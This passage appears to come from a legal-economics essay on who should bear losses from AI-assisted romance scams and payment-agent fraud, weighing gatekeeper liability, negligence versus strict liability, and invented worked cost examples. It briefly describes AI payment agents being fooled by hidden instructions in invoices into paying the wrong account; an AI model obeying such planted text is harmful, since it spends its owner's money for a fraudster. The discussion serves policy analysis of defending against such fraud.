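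One argument for holding the model's developer liable is that only the developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, and a single improvement could protect the customers of thousands of deployers. Another is that a small deployer may be unable to pay. But the developer usually doesn't know whether a deployer will use the model to summarise invoices or to pay them, and no developer can yet promise that a model will resist every hidden instruction. Holding the developer liable would be easier to justify if it had sold the model as safe for payments or concealed a known weakness. A company that builds both the model and the agent would be liable as the deployer anyway.

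## Which romance scam rules would work for AI deployers?

A duty to remove known scammers would suit a persona service like Mark's, as would liability for losses it carelessly failed to prevent. Automatic refunds fit companies whose AI agents make payments, because those companies can see the payments. Immunity is a poor fit for most deployers because their software often writes the lie itself.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

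In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The cheapest cost avoider in a romance scam is the scammer, since Mark could have prevented Carol's loss at no cost by not lying to her. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, explain that holding the scammer liable isn't enough, because the threat of liability doesn't deter someone who is hard to find or can't pay. The law then has to look to the next cheapest avoider, and to whether that company would act without being made to.

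Spier and Van Loo think the argument for liability is strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders", people the service can harm even if they never use it. A company may lose users it harms, but it has no such reason to avoid harming strangers.

On this reasoning, the case against the persona service is stronger than the case against the dating app. Carol was the app's customer, and people like her will leave an app full of scammers. She never used the persona service and had probably never heard of it. The service's customers don't suffer when someone defrauds her, and some would pay more for a version that produced more convincing lies.

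### When should a gatekeeper pay?

A gatekeeper is someone who can stop a wrong by refusing to help with it, such as an accountant who won't sign a client's false accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out when the law should make gatekeepers liable. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which are roughly these:

- The misconduct is serious and practicable penalties can't deter it.
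- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
- The law can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The persona service meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third, because Mark could switch to another service or a downloaded model. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how much its checks cost and how much fraud they catch.

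*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses similar reasoning to argue that internet providers should be liable for viruses their subscribers spread. Lichtman and Posner add that liability can be useful even if a company cannot prevent more harm. A company that pays for the harm will raise its prices, so people will use the harmful service less. But they would not hold a telephone company liable for crank calls, because monitoring calls to reduce them would invade privacy and disrupt honest conversations.

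*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out how much of the loss a gatekeeper should pay. In the model, a platform charges accounts a fee and can spend money on finding and blocking harmful ones. Suppose a harmful account gains £30 from each user it deals with and has a 50% chance of causing £100 of harm. A safe account gains £20 and has a 10% chance of causing the same harm. The platform charges both kinds of account £20, the most a safe account will pay. The wrongdoers can't pay damages.

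Leaving a harmful account in place then costs society £20 on average, which is the £50 of expected harm minus the account's £30 gain. The platform will put the right effort into blocking such accounts if each one it leaves in place also costs the platform £20. This happens if the platform has to pay for 80% of the harm, because its expected bill of £40 minus the £20 fee is £20. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would spend too much on detection.

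That result depends on counting the harmful account's £30 as a benefit to society. This makes sense for a seller of risky but useful goods, but not for a fraudster. If only the platform's £20 fee counts as a benefit, leaving the account in place costs society £30, and the platform should pay the full £100. So this argument for partial liability doesn't apply to romance scams.

In the model, a liable platform can sometimes drive out harmful users just by raising its price, but only if they are willing to pay less than safe users. A scammer who expects thousands of pounds from a victim will pay more for a persona than a shy man who wants to practise flirting would, so the service would have to check its customers.

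### A worked example

Suppose that a persona service has a million customers, and that scammers among them cause £10 million of losses a year. Checks costing £2.50 a customer would prevent 40% of those losses. The checks are worth having, because they cost £2.5 million and save £4 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

| What the service is liable for | Cost to the service without checks | Cost to the service with checks | What it does |
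| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole loss | £10 million | £8.5 million (£2.5 million for checks, £6 million for remaining losses) | Checks |
| Half the loss | £5 million | £5.5 million (£2.5 million plus £3 million) | Doesn't check |
| Nothing | £0 | £2.5 million | Doesn't check |
| Losses caused by its negligence | £4 million | £2.5 million | Checks |

An immune service has no financial reason to check, since the victims aren't its customers. A service that bears half the loss saves only £2 million by checking, which is less than the checks cost. Any rule that divides losses equally has this problem. Britain's equal split between banks still led many of them to improve, presumably because some precautions cost less than half of the losses they prevented.

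*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake. When several companies can each reduce a harm, a company that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. One way to avoid both problems is to charge each company for the losses its own missing precautions would have prevented. The persona service would then pay £4 million.

The service may not be the cheapest cost avoider, though. If the victims' banks could prevent the same £4 million of losses for £1 million, it would be wasteful to make the service spend £2.5 million. But if the banks' checks and the service's would catch different scams, both could be worth having.

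### What a negligence rule changes

If a court would consider the checks reasonable, the service spends £2.5 million on them to avoid liability for negligence, and the victims bear the remaining £6 million in losses.

Strict liability would lead to the same checks here but make the service pay that £6 million as well. If it passed on all its costs, each customer would pay £8.50 more a year, compared with £2.50 under negligence. The higher price would reflect the harm the service does, so fewer people would use it. Hua and Spier prefer strict liability for platforms partly for this reason, according to Spier and Van Loo. But honest customers would pay for frauds they had nothing to do with.

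The negligence rule works only if the court can judge which checks were reasonable. Suppose the service thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would call it careless for not checking. Skipping the checks then costs it £2 million on average, so it skips them. It will check only if it puts that chance above 62.5%.

A court can also demand too much. An extra check that costs £3 million and would prevent only £1 million of the remaining losses isn't worth buying. But the service will buy it anyway if it fears that a court would otherwise call it careless and make it pay the full £6 million. Under strict liability it wouldn't, because the check would reduce its bill by only £1 million.

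Strict liability spares courts from comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, as they must under the "Learned Hand test". Calabresi and Hirschoff argued for a strict liability test instead. Spier and Van Loo agree that judges find such comparisons difficult, especially when technology changes quickly. But they expect strict liability to produce many more lawsuits, although each would be simpler, and they favour a fault rule for ordinary cases in which reasonable care would prevent the harm.

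Written standards would make a fault rule more predictable. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), AI companies are already developing shared practices, such as outside audits and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Courts could treat these practices as the minimum for reasonable care. An industry that writes its own standard may set it too low, so a regulator should probably have to approve the standard before courts rely on it.

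### Testing the four rules

AI can be involved in a romance scam as a tool the scammer uses, a persona an AI company runs, or an agent acting for the victim. A rule that worked for dating sites or banks will work for AI companies only if those companies share the feature that made the rule workable.

| Rule | What made it workable | A scammer uses the company's AI | The company runs the persona | An AI agent acts for the victim |
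| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity | Somebody else wrote the harmful words | Only for help such as spelling and translation | No | No |
| Warning and removal | A known customer | Removal yes, warnings sometimes | No outside scammer to remove | Warnings yes |
| Automatic reimbursement | A visible payment, an identifiable loss and a closed group of regulated firms | No | For the company's own charges | Yes, if the law regulates agent providers |
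| Loss shared by fault | Regulated firms whose conduct one body can examine | Yes, if AI companies join the scheme | Rarely needed | Yes |

**Immunity.** Websites had a good claim to immunity because users wrote the harmful words, and wrote too many for any website to check. The same is true of a translation tool, but not of a service that invents emergencies or runs its own fake lovers, because that service writes the harmful words itself.

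Immunity would do less damage with payment agents, because customers can stop using an agent that loses their money. Hua and Spier find that a platform needs no liability if its users can see how hard it works to protect them and they take the whole risk into account. But Carol can't see whether her agent will obey hidden text in an invoice, so she can't reward a company for preventing this.

The fear behind Section 230 was that liability would make companies withdraw useful services. Spier and Van Loo argue that this risk should affect the size of damages and the choice between strict liability and negligence, but doesn't justify eliminating liability. That seems right for deployers. Developers of general models have a better case for protection, but current law already protects them considerably by usually requiring proof that they knew of the fraud.

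**Warning and removal.** A dating site can send a fraud ban notification because it knows both the scammer's account and everyone he wrote to. The persona service knows Mark and can close his account, but it can warn Carol only if it sends the messages itself, not if Mark copies its drafts into another app. The developer that supplies the model is even less able to warn Carol or remove Mark, because its customer is the persona service. It could cut off the service, but every honest customer of the service would lose access too.

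Legislators shouldn't copy the trigger in the American warning law, which is the company's own ban, because a company can avoid the duty to warn by not looking for scammers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls this the "head-in-the-sand" approach and favours a low threshold for action that gatekeepers can't easily avoid. For a persona service, the duty could begin when it receives a credible complaint or an alert from its own software.

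That could tempt the service to switch off its alerts. *Operational Agency* (2026) would increase the temptation by treating a developer as knowing about any risk its own system flagged. The law would therefore need to discourage companies from failing to keep records too. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that "missing evidence is not neutral" if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could presume that the missing records would have helped the victim.

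Warnings may work better for payment agents than for dating sites. If a provider learns that hidden text in an invoice has fooled one agent, it can search for other agents that received the same invoice and alert their owners. Unlike romance scam victims, the owners have no emotional attachment to the sender, so they are likely to believe the warning.

**Automatic reimbursement.** Britain could make banks refund scam victims because a bank can see each payment, its records show how much the victim lost, and the two banks involved belong to the same payment system. The persona service has none of these advantages. It doesn't see Carol's transfers and can't tell how much of her loss its messages caused. Mark might also have used one company's AI to translate, another's to write and a third's for a video call, and Carol wouldn't know which company to claim from.

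If a company runs the fake lover and charges Carol for each message, it knows exactly what she paid. A rule requiring it to refund those charges automatically would be simple to apply and would remove its profit from the deception.

Romance scam rules would best suit AI agents that make payments. The provider of such an agent knows the customer, the payment and the amount, and could make the agent ask the customer before paying an account whose details have changed. However, these providers are not a closed group of regulated firms. A licensed payment company already has a regulator, but the provider of a general assistant that logs in to a bank with the customer's password may not. If the law required all providers of payment agents to be licensed, the bank could refund the customer and recover a share of the refund from the provider.

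That share shouldn't automatically be half because, as the worked example shows, a provider that bears only half the loss may skip a worthwhile precaution. If the bank couldn't have noticed anything wrong and the provider skipped the confirmation, the provider should pay for the whole loss.

Australia's scheme, which divides the loss according to fault, is the easiest to extend to a persona service because it doesn't require the service to see the payment. An ombudsman would ask what each company knew and what it failed to do. The government would first have to designate AI companies as a regulated industry and write a code for them, as it plans to do for banks and platforms. Without a code, the ombudsman would have the same trouble as a court in judging which checks were reasonable.

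A narrower version would follow the EU's new payment rules, under which a platform that leaves reported fraud online must repay a bank that has refunded the victim. A persona service that ignored a credible report about a customer could have to do the same. If the service ignored another woman's complaint after Carol's second transfer, and Carol's bank refunded all four British transfers, the service would repay the bank for the last two, about £10,000. Nobody would have to decide whether the service's checks were reasonable overall, but the bank would first have to find out which service Mark had used.

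For payment agents, Singapore's checklist may suit a fault scheme better than a broad standard would. A provider's records can show within minutes whether it asked the customer to confirm new bank details.

### Are product makers or employers a better comparison?

Some writers think the law should treat AI companies like manufacturers, because an AI system produces something new rather than passing on what other people say, as a platform does. *Operational Agency* would let victims sue a developer over a defective design, using the system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of the developer's choices. It would reduce the developer's responsibility if the user's own conduct contributed to the harm. Product law can already help people other than the product's user. In Lichtman and Posner's example, someone injured by a careless driver may be able to recover damages from the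 car's manufacturer if a better design would have prevented the accident.

The comparison works well for an agent that obeys hidden instructions, because the agent has failed at what its owner bought it to do. It is harder to apply to the persona service, because software that writes convincing messages in an invented character is working as its makers intended. A victim would have to show that a safer design could have stopped Mark without ruining the service for novelists. Product law also often excludes purely financial losses.

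The other comparison is with employers, who are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Lichtman and Posner explain that employers can screen, train and monitor their staff, and that the law makes them strictly liable because investigating every accident would be too cumbersome. The comparison is appealing because an AI persona does a job that scam compounds give to human workers.

But if Mark directs the persona, he is the employer, and making him liable doesn't help Carol. The persona service is more like an agency that supplies him with staff. The employer comparison fits a company that runs its own fake lovers, just as Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot said. It would favour the bank in the case of a payment agent, because the agent works for Carol.

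*Acting with AI* tries to address this by asking who planned and controlled what the AI did. The developer could be at fault if the AI worked like an independent contractor, while product liability would apply if it was merely a tool. This approach is more flexible, but a court would have to reconstruct the conversation between the user and the AI. When a customer commits fraud, the gatekeeper comparison still seems the most useful, because the main question is what the company could have done to stop him.

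*The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) shows that the law already makes large companies, not just websites, police third parties in fields such as environmental and consumer protection.

### Objections to making deployers pay

The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. Honest customers tell a persona service things they would tell nobody else, and a service that fears liability might have its staff read them. Lichtman and Posner's point about crank calls applies even more strongly here. The service could reduce the intrusion by first checking complaints, payment details and the number of people each character is writing to, and having staff read messages only if one of these raised a suspicion. This would miss some careful scammers, but the added privacy is probably worth it.

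Companies may also refuse too many honest people. Suppose the service earns £50 a year from each customer and has flagged ten accounts, one of which belongs to a scammer who would take £5,000. If the service is liable for that loss, it will close all ten accounts, because it earns only £500 from them. But if a £20 identity check would expose the scammer, the service could check all ten for £200 and keep the nine honest customers. This problem is therefore worst where companies have no cheap way to tell honest customers from scammers.

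Hua and Spier find that wrongful blocking can justify more liability, because a platform loses a fee whenever it blocks a safe account and so checks accounts too little. But the basic version of their model assumes that users gain nothing from dealing with safe accounts, so it leaves out what honest customers lose when those accounts are blocked. To account for such losses, Spier and Van Loo would subtract the benefits to other users from the damages a platform pays. In one of their examples, content causes 40 of harm but gives users 15 of benefit and earns the platform 30. The total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, but a platform liable for 40 would remove the content because it earns only 30. With damages of 25, the platform would keep it, but a court would have to be able to measure the benefit to users.

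Lichtman and Posner, by contrast, would rather subsidise a service that benefits people who don't pay for it than let it take less care. Restaurants bring trade to neighbouring businesses, but nobody suggests that cities should stop enforcing the health code to keep more restaurants open. Even so, a customer whose account is wrongly closed needs a way to appeal. Van Loo (2020) warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that badly designed duties give private enforcers "unaccountable authority".

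Many checks cost nearly as much for a small company as for a large one. If a service with 10,000 customers causes £100,000 of losses, a £250,000 checking system that prevents 40% of them would cost far more than the £40,000 it saved. The service could buy cheaper checks from a specialist, and a duty to act on complaints would cost it little. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because scammers would move to the exempt services.

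A small company may also be unable to pay what it owes. If the service in the worked example had only £2 million in assets, it could never lose more than that, so it wouldn't spend £2.5 million on checks even if it were liable for the whole £10 million. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged less for services with good checks. Making the model's developer liable is another option, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that the developer might pass the cost on through higher fees. Unless each persona service's fee depended on its own record, higher fees wouldn't encourage services to check their customers and would mostly burden honest businesses.

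Downloadable models weaken the argument further, because blocked scammers may switch to them. The checks in the worked example block £4 million of fraud. If scammers then commit more than £1.5 million of it with downloaded models, the checks cost more than they save. The service would still run the checks, because its own liability falls by the full £4 million. So a legislature needs to know how much fraud has moved to downloaded models, which it can't learn by counting banned accounts.

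Zittrain predicted in 2006 that when central services disappeared, pressure would shift to software developers, and that lawmakers might ask them for a way to recall or modify programs after release. Developers can't recall copied models, so making them liable would do little about existing copies, although it might discourage the release of new models, including for honest uses. Rules for persona services are a better answer because they would still affect scammers who, like Mark, subscribe to one because running a model takes skill and equipment.

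Finally, most people who use a general-purpose model don't use it for romance. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million customers, and scammers among them cause the same £10 million of losses. Checks at £2.50 a customer would cost £250 million and still save only £4 million. A court that thought in terms of reasonable precautions shouldn't require these checks. It could reasonably expect the company to investigate specific complaints, because the cost of doing so depends on how many accounts people report, not on how many customers the company has.
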